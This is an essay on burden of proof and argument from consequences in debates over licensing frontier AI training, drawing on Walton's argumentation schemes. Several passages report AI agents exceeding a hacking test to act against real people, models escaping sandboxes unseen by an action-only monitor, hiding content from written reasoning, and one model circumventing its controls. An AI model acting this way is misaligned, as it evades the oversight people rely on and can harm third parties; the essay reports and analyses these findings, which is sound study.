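# Burden of proof and precautionary reasoning in arguments about speculative AI risks

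## What the dispute is about

Governments, developers and campaigners disagree about the level of danger from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof, which is the obligation to support a claim or proposal to a set standard or have it rejected. Some hold that critics must show a system to be dangerous before anyone restricts it, while others hold that developers must show it to be safe before they build it.

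A hypothetical licence proposal, simpler than any real legislation, illustrates the dispute. It would bar developers from training a model more capable than today's best until an outside body accepts their case that people can keep the model under control. A supporter might argue that without the licence, some developer may train a model that nobody can control, and humanity may permanently lose control over AI. An opponent might argue that the licence may delay or prevent cures for diseases and better defences against attack, and may let a less careful rival take the lead.

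Supporters and opponents of a ban on training stronger AI models both use what logicians call an argument from negative consequences, reasoning from harm that may follow to a conclusion about what to do. Each side then asks the other for proof. Supporters want developers to demonstrate control before training starts, while opponents want evidence that a stronger model would escape control before anyone forbids training it. If neither side can supply that proof, whichever has the burden of proof loses, so deciding who has the burden can settle the dispute without any new evidence about the models.

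The licence depends on what "frontier" means. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes general-purpose AI as systems that perform a wide variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for computing power. Qiao and colleagues also say the boundary shifts with a model's tools, permissions and operating environment. This makes the phrase "more capable than today's best" hard to apply. Developers can improve an existing model by refining it after its initial training or by letting it use more computing power on each answer, and Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come this way. An outside body would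 need a measure of capability and a ruling on which of these changes count as training.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, gives a reason to license training and not just release. It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. AISI reports an example from its own testing in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During a test of their hacking abilities, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) went well beyond the task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened internet access before it resumed most of its work. A rule about public release would not cover this kind of harm.

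### A claim, a proposal and a rule about proof

Arguments over the licence tend to mix three questions. Whether a stronger model may escape control is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer. Whether to adopt the licence is a question of policy, which depends not only on the danger but also on whether the outside body can tell a sound case from a weak one, what would be lost by delay, and whether rivals would wait. Who must prove what is a question of procedure, and it determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

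People can answer these questions independently. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, but it also writes that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Someone else might want a licence with the burden of proof reversed, so that the outside body must approve the training unless it can show that the model would be dangerous. The two licences would be worded similarly, but the reversed one would block far less training.

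Qiao and colleagues' argument shows how easily the questions merge. They write that humanity lacks rigorous scientific guarantees that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds the best human performance across important domains, will remain controllable. They then urge caution in research, development and use until developers or others have established adequate safety and control. But a missing guarantee of safety is not evidence of danger. Critics have no proof of danger either, so the missing guarantee counts against development only if developers carry the burden of proof. Qiao and colleagues also say the consequences could be severe and irreversible. That is a reason to place the burden on developers, but it is a separate premise that an opponent may dispute.

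Several companies faced a smaller version of the choice in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies' tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and that the companies released the models with additional safeguards. The companies thus treated their failure to exclude the harm as a reason to add safeguards, but not as a reason to withhold the models. Accepting a burden of proof does not settle what should happen when someone fails to meet it.

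### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

Burdens of proof would matter less if everyone knew the odds. In decision theory, "risk" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, quotes the textbook definition by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. People decide under risk when each action leads to one of several specific outcomes with known probabilities, and under uncertainty when those probabilities are unknown or not even meaningful. The economist Frank Knight had drawn the distinction earlier. Hansson illustrates risk with roulette and uncertainty with an explorer about to enter a jungle where no human has set foot. Tigers and poisonous snakes live there, but the explorer can only guess at the chance of an attack, and there may also be dangerous species that nobody has heard of.

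When probabilities are known, people can add dangers up. If an operation carries a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of another that kills one, Hansson calculates the expected toll as 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 deaths. If the probabilities in the licence dispute were known, an analyst could compare the expected losses with and without the licence. That would make the argument much shorter, but some disagreement would remain, because many people weigh a small chance of a vast disaster more heavily than its expected toll.

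But the best source for the figures is a record of past accidents. Airbag failure rates, for example, come from collision statistics, which apply to a new car model only if the design has hardly changed. The licence proposal concerns models more capable than any that exist, so there can be no accident statistics for them. The record of weaker models applies only to the extent that stronger models behave like them, and whether they do is part of the dispute.

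When engineers lack a record of past accidents, they sometimes estimate the risk by tracing the chain of failures that would lead to an accident and combining their probabilities. Hansson explains why this can mislead. If each of two safety valves has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a year, multiplying gives 1 in 250,000 for both (his text misprints the figure as 1 in 25,000). This is valid only if the failures are independent, and poor maintenance or extreme heat may disable both valves at once. AI developers who stack safeguards in layers face the same difficulty. For example, a model that can detect when it is being observed might get past both a monitor that checks its actions and one that reads its written reasoning. Also, no one can be sure they have listed every chain of failures that ends in disaster.

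That leaves expert judgement, but expert views vary widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports this from Bengio and colleagues' survey in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. People also tend to be too confident in their own estimates, so Hansson wants to clearly distinguish probabilities based on observed frequencies from those given by experts.

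With technologies that do not exist yet, more than the probabilities may be unknown. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this "great uncertainty". People may not know what options they have, what the consequences could be, whether they can rely on experts, or how to value the outcomes. The licence proposal involves some of each. Nobody has settled what a convincing case for control would contain, so it is unclear how strict a licence the supporter is proposing. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus for an outside body to rely on, and note that most AI-specific standards for risk management predate frontier AI and address narrow systems. Nor have people agreed how long a delay to a cure is acceptable in exchange for a smaller chance of catastrophe.

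Hansson was writing about nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules. Its critics feared self-replicating machines that would replace the human race, while its most enthusiastic supporters promised cheap solar energy and devices in the bloodstream that would attack cancer cells. He judged the hopes to be as uncertain as the fears, for the same reasons. Each camp saw the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played it down in its own. It is easy to do the same in the licence dispute, because losing control of AI and missing out on cures are both forecasts about models that nobody has trained.

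### How strong the evidence is

Unlike the nanotechnology of 2005, the AI systems of 2026 exist and people can test them. A speculative risk is a possible harm with no record of occurrences from which to estimate a probability, and by that definition some AI risks are no longer speculative. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence uneven. It is robust for some harms, but for those that depend on future capabilities it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

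Cyberattacks and fraud using AI are demonstrated risks. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Qiao and colleagues report that the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards held about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. They caution that the monitor collects media reports, so harm may not have grown at the same rate as the records. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. The opponent of the licence counts on better models to improve security, and that argument depends on defenders gaining more.

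Researchers have observed some weakening of human oversight of AI. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other evidence. In May 2026 AISI published a report, introduced as *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that drew on 25 interviews with experts to set out how oversight could degrade. By December it had measurements from tests before deployment. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from these tests, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

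The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the tests in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). One measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning, which monitors often read. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve. In another test, the researchers told models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate for a newer model from an undisclosed developer was 32%.

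These results support a narrower claim than the 45% headline figure would on its own. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Models have also become better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning, but AISI saw this when it instructed them to do so, and has no data on how common it is in ordinary use. However, 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI found declines in monitorability in their own new models, and that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

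Human extinction through loss of control remains a conjecture. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This would require systems to have several capabilities at once, including evading oversight, working autonomously for long periods and resisting shutdown. They would also need a tendency to use those capabilities against human intentions, and enough access and permissions to do damage. Still more would have to go wrong to cause extinction. The December findings bear on evading oversight, so they make the scenario somewhat more credible but don't establish its probability. Qiao and colleagues describe real-world exposure to catastrophic risks as limited, with evidence mainly from capability tests and expert assessments.

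Grades like these go out of date. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet sustain long autonomous work and that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. By November 2026, Qiao and colleagues could cite an OpenAI model that had circumvented its controls and affected real infrastructure. Their chart of the length of tasks that agents complete half the time carried a warning that estimates beyond 16 hours of human work were highly uncertain. None of this amounts to loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense, but a reader who relied in December on a grading from February would have been misled.

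Conjectured dangers can also turn out not to exist. In 1969 a letter in the journal *Nature* warned against producing polywater, a supposed new form of water that might grow at the expense of ordinary water and destroy all life on Earth. Researchers soon showed that polywater does not exist. Hansson points out that if they had heeded the warning, nobody would have tried to repeat the experiments, and the error might have stood. The licence would have some of the same drawback, since it could delay the models on which people would test the fear. The parallel is incomplete, because researchers could keep testing existing models, and AISI's measurements show how much they can learn that way.

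## Arguments from bad consequences and the questions that test them

Both sides of the licence dispute argue from negative consequences. The philosopher Douglas Walton (2009), in *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences*, treats this as one of many argumentation schemes, which are standard forms of everyday argument. The scheme for an argument from negative consequences has one premise and a conclusion:

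- Premise: if someone brings about A, bad consequences will plausibly follow.
- Conclusion: people should not bring about A.

The scheme for an argument from positive consequences has the same form. If A will plausibly have good consequences, people should bring A about.

In Walton's example, a doctor tells a patient not to eat too much salt because it raises blood pressure, which is bad for the patient. The doctor makes a prediction and a value judgement, and the scheme's term "bad consequences" covers both. Separating them helps because a person can accept one and reject the other. In the licence dispute, few people would reject the value judgements, since hardly anyone wants to lose control of AI or wait longer for cures. The disagreement is about the predictions and how to weigh one bad result against another.

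Walton attaches three critical questions to the scheme, which are standard questions for testing an argument of this type:

1. Likelihood: how probable or plausible is it that the cited consequences will occur?
2. Evidence: what evidence, if any, supports the claim that they will?
3. Opposite consequences: are there consequences of the opposite value that people ought to take into account?

An example from Aristotle's *Rhetoric* shows why likelihood and evidence are not enough. Education makes people wise, but it also makes others envy them. One speaker argues against education because we should avoid envy, and another argues for it because we should be wise. Both predictions may be true and well supported, and both speakers use the same form of argument, so the form doesn't show which of them is right. Training a stronger AI model could likewise lead both to a cure and to a loss of control.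 The opponent can even present the same facts under either scheme, with a cure as a good consequence of training or its delay as a bad consequence of the licence.

### Conclusions that hold for now

Arguments from consequences are presumptive, meaning that they make a conclusion acceptable for now and leave the other side to answer. In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion, whatever people learn later. Macagno (2010) explains in *Dialectical and Heuristic Arguments* that a presumptive conclusion holds while knowledge is incomplete, and that people can withdraw it when they learn more. If John's hat is not on its peg, someone who knows his habits may presume that he has left the house. The presumption was sensible even if John then turns up in the kitchen and it has to be withdrawn.

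Critics can defeat a presumption without proving the opposite. Californian law presumes that a person is dead if nobody has heard from them for five years. Macagno applies a rule of this kind to a Mr Miller, who left his wife in 1957, telephoned a few days later and was never heard from again. An opponent would only need to show that Miller left shortly after a woman he had been seeing disappeared, and that he phoned to say he meant to start a new life in California, because his silence would then have another explanation. An opponent of the licence can reply to some of the evidence on AI in the same way. In AISI's sandbox tests, the models tried to break out because researchers had told them to. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether models would try unprompted, although they still show what the models can do.

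A presumption needs a reason. Macagno points out that someone can assume Bob is ill without any grounds, but can't reasonably presume it while admitting there are none. By that standard, merely saying that a stronger model might escape control doesn't create a presumption in favour of a licence.

A presumptive argument can still be strong. J. Anthony Blair (1998), in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes for Presumptive Reasoning*, objects to Walton's description of such reasoning as inherently tentative. In Blair's example, a specialist examines his arthritic knee and prescribes ibuprofen, other doctors would prescribe the same, and Blair has no condition that makes the drug unsafe. He then has an extremely strong reason to take it, even though a new discovery could in principle overturn the advice.

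### Goals, means and side effects

People who propose a policy usually start from a goal. In what Walton calls practical reasoning, someone has a goal, believes that an action is a means to it, and concludes that they ought to act. Five critical questions test this reasoning:

- Do other goals conflict with this one?
- Are there other means of reaching it?
- Which of the means is the most efficient?
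- Is the action practically possible?
- What other consequences would it have?

An argument from negative consequences is a way of answering the last of these questions, which is about side effects. The supporter's goal is to keep people in control of AI, and the licence is the means. The opponent replies that delayed cures would be a side effect. A developer might instead start from the goal of curing disease, with a stronger model as the means. A critic would then raise loss of control as a side effect.

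The other questions about practical reasoning expose a gap in the supporter's argument. If training stronger models unchecked would plausibly end in disaster, it follows for now that developers should not train them unchecked, but not that this licence is the right check. Tighter limits on what a model can reach during training might remove much of the danger with fewer drawbacks, or the outside body might be unable to judge the cases it receives.

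### Beliefs, threats and fears

Some logic textbooks list the argument from consequences as a fallacy, but the mistake they mean is judging whether a belief is true by the effects of holding or voicing it. In an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher that Walton discusses, a speaker says that the United States had justice on its side in the Mexican War, and that questioning this is unpatriotic and would comfort the country's enemies. Those reasons may support keeping quiet, but they have no bearing on which side was right. The speaker has switched from the question of what is true to the question of what to do. Someone who argues that a defendant must be found guilty because an acquittal would cause riots makes the same switch. The risk of riots isn't evidence of guilt, though it may be a reason to hold the trial elsewhere.

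Both developers and campaigners can make this mistake about AI. A developer might reason that a model must be safe because the company could not survive if it were dangerous. A campaigner might argue that people should treat a model as dangerous because wrongly assuming it is safe would be disastrous, and then tell them that it is dangerous. The campaigner's advice may be sound, but it is a conclusion about policy presented as a finding about the model.

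Moving between questions of fact and questions of action is often legitimate. Walton describes legislators debating a dam who call in engineers and ecologists to learn its likely cost and environmental effects, which helps them decide. Legislators considering the licence could similarly stop to ask how likely models are to escape control, as long as they do not choose the answer that makes their decision easiest.

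A threat has the form of an argument from negative consequences with two more premises: the speaker can bring about the bad result, and declares that they will do so if the listener goes ahead. Walton's example of a disguised threat is a man selling "protection" who mentions that the last person to refuse it had an unfortunate accident, and who can later say he was only giving a warning. The same ambiguity can arise over the licence. An economist who predicts that developers will move abroad is giving a warning, while a developer that promises to leave if the law passes is making a threat. Legislators should still consider the possible departure when it is threatened, but its likelihood then depends partly on the developer, which may be bluffing. Walton accepts threats as a normal part of negotiation, for example between unions and management, but they are irrelevant in a discussion about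 what is true.

An argument can appeal to fear without making a threat. "You should stop drinking unless you want to die young like your father" may frighten the listener, but Walton thinks it may be good advice. That depends on whether drink killed the father, how much each man drank, and how alike they are in other ways. If the comparison fails, the argument is weak but not fallacious. Arguments about AI that mention human extinction are also frightening, but that is no objection to them. The danger is that a frightened audience will not ask the critical questions. Walton warns that arguments from consequences can persuade people far more than their reasons justify.

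### Slippery slopes

A slippery slope argument is a chain of arguments from negative consequences in which each step leads to the next until the chain ends in catastrophe. In *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, Walton (2015) borrows two examples to distinguish it from an ordinary argument from negative consequences. Someone who opposes legalising cannabis makes an ordinary argument if they say it would cause more lung disease, and a slippery slope argument if they say it would soften attitudes to harder drugs until heroin became legal too.

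Walton's scheme for slippery slope arguments has six premises. Someone is considering a first step, and that step would lead to others. Part of the sequence is a grey zone with no clear edges. The person can stop until some point in that zone, but beyond it they are compelled to continue, and the sequence ends in a catastrophe that they should avoid if possible. In Walton's example, a father warns his daughter against trying heroin. She could stop at first, but dependence would build up, and she could not tell in advance which dose would leave her unable to stop. Walton calls the forces that push a person along the slope "drivers", which here are pleasure at the beginning and withdrawal symptoms later.

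The supporter's usual argument for the licence is not a slippery slope, because a single training run could produce the model that nobody can control. In a version that is a slippery slope, developers might hand a little more of their work to AI agents each month, saving money without visible harm, until they could no longer manage without them. But in Walton's scheme, losing control means only that people can no longer stop taking further steps. Developers could depend on systems that still obey them, so a supporter who uses this version has to explain how that dependence would lead to systems that nobody controls.

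A chain of this kind is at most as strong as its weakest step, and usually weaker. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Speakers often hide the weak steps by mentioning only the first and the last. When Britain decided in February 2015 to allow the creation of babies with genetic material from three people, critics called it the first step towards designer babies. *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not automatically mean approving others. Walton considers the reply basically correct, because the critics had not said what would drive the country from one approval to the next. An opponent who calls the licence the first step towards state control of all software would likewise have to explain what would lead from each step to the next.

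People can also answer a slippery slope argument by proposing a bright line, a clear limit within the grey zone at which they will stop. Legislatures and courts often draw such lines and refine them as new cases arise. The licence is an attempt at a bright line, but it will be clear only if people agree on how to measure capability.

### Testing the two licence arguments

Supporters and opponents of the licence both claim only that harm may follow. Walton's premise is stronger because it requires that the consequences will plausibly occur. The weaker claim is easier to defend but gives people less reason to act. If "may" means only that harm is possible, both sides can make such claims without limit.

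Dismissing either argument as speculation would be too hasty. Walton considers that response too harsh even for slippery slope arguments about the distant future, because people rely on predictions whenever they decide what to do. But he also expects such arguments to have a lot of support.

The supporter could answer the question about likelihood by dividing the prediction into the separate conditions for losing control, such as a model's capabilities, tendencies and access, and saying how likely each one is. An adequate answer need not be a single number. The word "permanently" in the supporter's argument adds the condition that people could never regain control, which is the hardest to support.

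AISI's sandbox tests are good evidence that a model can get past a monitor that sees only its actions. There is less evidence that models would do such things against people's wishes, though incidents like the one in AISI's cyber tests provide some. A supporter could strengthen the case by showing that such behaviour persists in ordinary use and becomes more common as models improve. None of these findings shows that people would be unable to regain control, so they support caution about training stronger models more than a prediction of permanent loss of control.

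The opponent's argument also combines claims that need separate support. The licence would almost certainly delay some training, because any review takes time, but that would not necessarily delay a cure. The opponent would have to say how long reviews would take, how often the outside body would refuse, why existing models could not do the same medical research, and why clinical trials would not hold up the treatment anyway. Good evidence might come from a research programme in which each new generation of models had brought measurable progress and today's best had reached its limit, but a list of diseases that AI might one day cure would not be enough.

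The claim that a less careful rival would take the lead is easier to check than the claims about cures and better defences, because it is partly about companies and governments that already exist. The opponent could name rivals that the licence would not cover, estimate how far behind they are, and compare their precautions with those of the developers the licence would cover.

Both sides are likely to cite experts when their own evidence runs out. Argument from expert opinion is a different scheme with its own critical questions. Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, list six, which concern the expert's credibility, field, exact statement and personal reliability, whether other experts agree, and whether the statement rests on evidence. Experts are so divided on loss of control that quoting one of them, alarmed or calm, settles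 little. Tomić (2007), in *Commentary on Chris Reed and Douglas Walton*, adds that people who cite an expert can seldom answer the question about evidence, because they lack the expertise to assess it. A legislator who lacks that expertise would do better to ask the experts directly for their evidence.

### Why a question should carry any weight

Walton's method depends on the idea that someone who accepts the premises of a good scheme, and has no answer to the argument, should accept the conclusion for now. Blair asks why they should. The popularity of a form of argument cannot justify it, since people often argue in ways that don't entitle them to their conclusions. His explanation is that refusing the conclusion would be inconsistent. Someone who grants the premises and the scheme, can point to nothing that would defeat the argument, and still refuses to accept the conclusion must be relying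 on an objection for which there is no evidence.

Blair thinks that each presumptive scheme also needs its own justification. Relying on experts makes sense because expertise involves knowledge, and people can only know what is true. Appeals to similar cases depend on fairness. A speeding driver may complain that the police let faster cars go, and the officer can reply that this driver is the one they caught. Blair does not develop a justification for arguments from consequences, but a similar one can be given. Someone who agrees that an action will have a bad result, and knows of nothing in its favour, would act against their own values by going ahead. In the licence dispute, each side knows of something in favour of what the other side wants. Either argument gives them a reason to accept its conclusion, but they could reject it without being inconsistent.

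Scholars also disagree about what a critical question does. Walton originally held that asking an appropriate question suspends the argument until its proponent answers. The philosopher Robert Pinto, whose objections Godden and Walton discuss, replies that merely asking a question doesn't suspend the argument. He thinks the questions show critics where they might find evidence against the argument, but critics still have to find it. Tomić similarly argues that an unanswered question leaves an argument criticised but not yet defeated. Treating it as defeated risks an appeal to ignorance, the mistake of drawing a conclusion from the mere absence of information.

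According to Godden and Walton, who has the burden of proof depends on the question and on how the critic uses it. When a question challenges an assumption the argument needs, the proponent has to defend that assumption, but when a question suggests an objection, the critic has to support it. For instance, if a critic asks whether there are other ways to reach a goal, the proponent can reply, "I can't think of any. Can you?" The critic must then name one or drop the point.

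This distinction fits Walton's three questions well. The questions about likelihood and evidence concern the premise that the consequences will plausibly occur, so whoever makes the prediction has to support it. A supporter of the licence cannot reply to a request for evidence by asking the opponent to prove that stronger models are safe. The question about opposite consequences introduces something new, so an opponent who asks whether the licence might also do harm has not weakened the case for it until they name a harm and give some reason to expect it.

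Pinto's objection still has some force after the proponent replies. Godden and Walton hold that a critic who finds an answer unsatisfactory must show what is wrong with it. If the proponent cites AISI's sandbox results, the critic can object that the testers told the models to escape, but cannot simply ask for more evidence. Without this rule, either side could block the other indefinitely, because there is always more to ask about a subject as uncertain as future AI. How good an answer must be depends on the standard of proof, which the rule does not set. Godden and Walton regard critical questions as covering the common ways a type of argument fails, so an argument can survive all three questions and still be wrong for some other reason.

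## Burden of proof and how it shifts

Courts often have to decide cases on incomplete evidence, so lawyers have worked out in detail who must prove what, and how strongly. They use "burden of proof" for several different obligations:

- Burden of persuasion: a party must prove its main claim to the required standard by the end of the trial, or lose. The law assigns this burden at the start and it never moves. In a criminal trial only the prosecution has it.
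- Burden of production: a party must offer evidence on a particular issue when that issue comes up, or the judge can decide it against them without asking the jury.
- Tactical burden: a party judges that it is likely to lose on an issue unless it presents more evidence. No rule assigns this burden.

Walton (2010), in *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs*, calls the burden of persuasion global. He calls the burden of production and the tactical burden local burdens, which arise as the argument proceeds and can pass from one side to the other.

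*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses an everyday example of the burden of persuasion from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M to stay out. M will invest only if he learns that the property is profitable. If M remains in doubt, he does nothing and B gets his way, so A bears what Wigmore called the risk of nonpersuasion. B still faces some risk, because he can't tell how strong an argument would persuade M.

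The licence proposal creates this situation twice. While legislators are considering it, the law stays as it is if they have doubts, so the supporter bears the risk of nonpersuasion. If they adopt it, the outside body takes M's place, and training can't go ahead if that body has doubts, so the developer bears the risk. Much of the licence's effect would come from moving this risk from critics to developers.

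### How strong the proof must be

Thomas Gordon and Walton defined four standards of proof in Carneades, a computer model of argument. Each standard adds a condition to the one before it:

1. Scintilla of evidence: at least one argument supports the claim.
2. Preponderance of the evidence: the evidence for the claim also weighs more than the evidence against it.
3. Clear and convincing evidence: the evidence for the claim also outweighs the evidence against it by a set margin.
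4. Beyond reasonable doubt: the weight of the evidence against the claim is also below a set limit.

Suppose an outside body gives a weight of 0.9 to the evidence that people can control a model and 0.3 to the evidence against. If clear and convincing evidence requires a margin of 0.5, the developer has met that standard, because 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. But if proof beyond reasonable doubt sets a limit of 0.2 on the weight of the contrary evidence, the developer has not met that standard. More successful tests would not help it do so unless they also reduced the weight of the contrary evidence. If that evidence were an unexplained escape from a sandbox, the developer would have to explain the escape.

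The definitions leave the user to weigh the evidence and choose the margin and the limit. Courts have long experience with this. Most civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, some exceptional ones require clear and convincing evidence, and criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A body that judged cases for control would have no such experience, and two bodies applying the same standard might reach opposite decisions.

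Some scholars doubt that legal burdens of proof belong in public debate. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* reports that Hahn and Oaksford consider it hasty to apply them to everyday argument. Gaskins complains that a growing style of public argument amounts to "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". In reply, Allen defends the courts' use of burdens because courts have to decide without certain knowledge and everyone at a trial knows the standards in advance. This defence doesn't extend to most arguments about AI, where nobody has announced a standard and there is no judge to apply one.

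The logician Alfred Sidgwick made a related objection in 1884, which *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) recounts. He argued that outside institutions with the authority to make rules, people who ignore a burden of proof face no consequence except that their claims stay untested and their audience unconvinced, so telling them to prove something is more like asking a favour. A critic who publicly demands that a developer prove its next model safe is in this position. The licence would turn the request into a requirement, because a developer that ignored the outside body could not lawfully train the model.

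### Walton on deliberation

Legislators usually start with a problem to solve, rather than a claim to prove as in a trial. Walton calls a discussion that looks for the best course of action a deliberation, and one that tests a claim a persuasion dialogue. In a deliberation, people begin by sharing information and suggesting ideas they may not be prepared to defend. They may point out weaknesses in their own ideas and strengths in other people's. Nobody has a burden of proof at this stage. Once someone advocates a proposal, they have to defend it, and the discussion works like a persuasion dialogue until it is time to decide.

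One of Walton's examples is a debate in the Rhode Island Assembly about no-fault car insurance, under which drivers claim from their own insurer no matter who caused the accident. Advocates said that premiums were too high. Opponents answered that the new system would make good drivers pay for bad ones and would not lower premiums. Walton imagines such a debate stalling when one side asks for proof that the system would lower premiums, the other asks for proof that it would not, and they end up arguing only about who has to prove what. He thinks making a proposal is much like making a claim, so the advocates have to support their proposal if challenged.

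Walton treats the trouble of changing systems as one more bad consequence of the proposal, which people can weigh with the others. This weighing already accounts for improvements too small to be worth the trouble, so people need no special rule that favours the existing system by requiring the advocates to show that theirs is much better.

Walton takes his next case from Wigmore. A man finds a purse on a crowded pavement, and a stranger claims it. The finder asks for proof and keeps the purse when the first answer is unconvincing, but hands it over once the stranger describes exactly what is in it. Walton sees this as a persuasion dialogue about who owns the purse, in which the stranger has the burden of proof and the finder can wait. An outside body considering a licence application would be in the finder's position. But the finder had a quick and nearly conclusive test, because a stranger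 would be unlikely to know what was in the purse. Nobody has a comparable test for whether people can control a model that does not exist yet.

The case closest to the licence involves contaminated heparin, an imported blood-thinning drug that had killed patients in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to show at the border that imported drug ingredients were unsafe. A member of a committee that wanted stronger powers over such imports suggested that the importing company should have to prove them safe instead. Walton considers two ways to understand this case. The first treats deliberation about public danger as a special kind, in which anyone who proposes something dangerous faces a heavy burden from the start. The second treats the burden at the border as the issue the committee is deliberating about, and the danger as an argument from negative consequences within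 that debate.

Walton prefers the second view. He concludes that neither side in a deliberation should start with a heavier burden, even when serious public harm is at stake. The burden can become unequal as the debate proceeds. Someone who alleges that a proposal would cause serious and irreversible harm must first give at least a scintilla of evidence. The proposer must then give evidence of safety, and how much they need depends on three factors:

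- how serious the harm is
- how likely it is
- what benefits of the proposal people might weigh against it, such as lives saved.

In the end, people should adopt the proposal with the strongest support, even if it is only slightly ahead.

This approach differs from simply requiring developers to prove safety, because the critic must argue first and the benefits count. But the critic needs only a scintilla of evidence, which one supporting argument can provide, so most of the dispute is then about how much evidence of safety the proposer must provide. Walton gives no formula for combining the three factors, and one of them, the likelihood of the harm, is unknown for a speculative risk.

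### The licence proposal, move by move

Suppose the supporter and the opponent argue before a committee of legislators. The supporter says, "Nobody should train a stronger model until an outside body accepts their case for control." The opponent asks, "Why not?" The supporter has to give a reason because the supporter made the proposal.

"Because we might lose control of it for good," the supporter says. "Look at what the agents did to real people in AISI's hacking tests." The supporter alleges grave and irreversible harm, so Walton requires only a scintilla of evidence. The incident is weak evidence of permanent loss of control, but weak evidence can meet that standard. If the committee accepts it, the local burden moves to the opponent, who wants training to continue.

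The opponent answers that AISI was able to pause those tests and that people stayed in control. This is some evidence of safety, and the two sides now argue about whether it is enough. The supporter says the harm would be about as serious as any could be, and that one contained incident is little evidence about stronger models. The opponent says the harm is unlikely and the benefits are large, because stronger models will find cures. That is a new claim, so the opponent has to support it.

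Suppose the opponent produces good evidence from a medical research programme and argues that patients will die while the outside body decides whether to grant a licence. Those deaths would also be serious and irreversible, and the licence is a proposal too, so the supporter now has to show that it is safe enough. The supporter might offer a time limit on reviews and point out that researchers could go on using existing models.

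A legislator then asks whether limiting what models can reach during training would be enough. Anyone who advocates this has to defend it in the same way. Finally, the committee compares all the proposals and chooses the one with the strongest support.

Walton's rule thus applies to harm from the licence as well as harm from training. This makes it fair but less decisive than either side would like, because each can place a burden on the other with modest evidence, and the committee still has to compare two grave harms.

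A committee can place equal burdens on both sides of its debate and still pass a law that places unequal ones. Legislators could debate the heparin problem even-handedly and still decide that importers must prove their shipments safe. Similarly, someone can accept Walton's view of deliberation and still support a law that puts the whole burden of persuasion on developers.

### Suggesting and recommending

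*Burdens of Proposing* (Godden and Wells, 2022) argues that people take on a burden of proof earlier than Walton allows. It distinguishes a proposal, which puts an option forward for consideration, from a recommendation, which says that people should take it. In later work, Walton and his co-authors held that someone who merely proposes an option has no burden of proof. They would even keep an undefended proposal under consideration, in case new information supports it.

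Godden and Wells reply with the example of a group at a Michigan conference choosing where to have dinner. One person suggests the Hard Rock Cafe, though the nearest is in Chicago, and the others treat it as a joke. Another suggests the Faculty Club, and someone objects that it admits only members. One of the group turns out to be a member and can sign the others in. The suggestion survives, but the person who made it can still be criticised, because for all he knew it was useless. A third speaker avoids this criticism by saying that they could go to an Italian restaurant if it were not so far away.

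From such cases Godden and Wells conclude that a proposer must be ready to show that an option is possible in four ways. Each raises a question about the licence:

- Worldly possibility: can anyone make a convincing case for control of a model that does not exist yet?
- Permissibility: do the legislators have authority over the developers they want to restrain?
- Usefulness for the goal: would the licence keep people in control if developers can improve existing models without a new training run?
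- Feasibility: can the outside body hire enough people who understand frontier AI?

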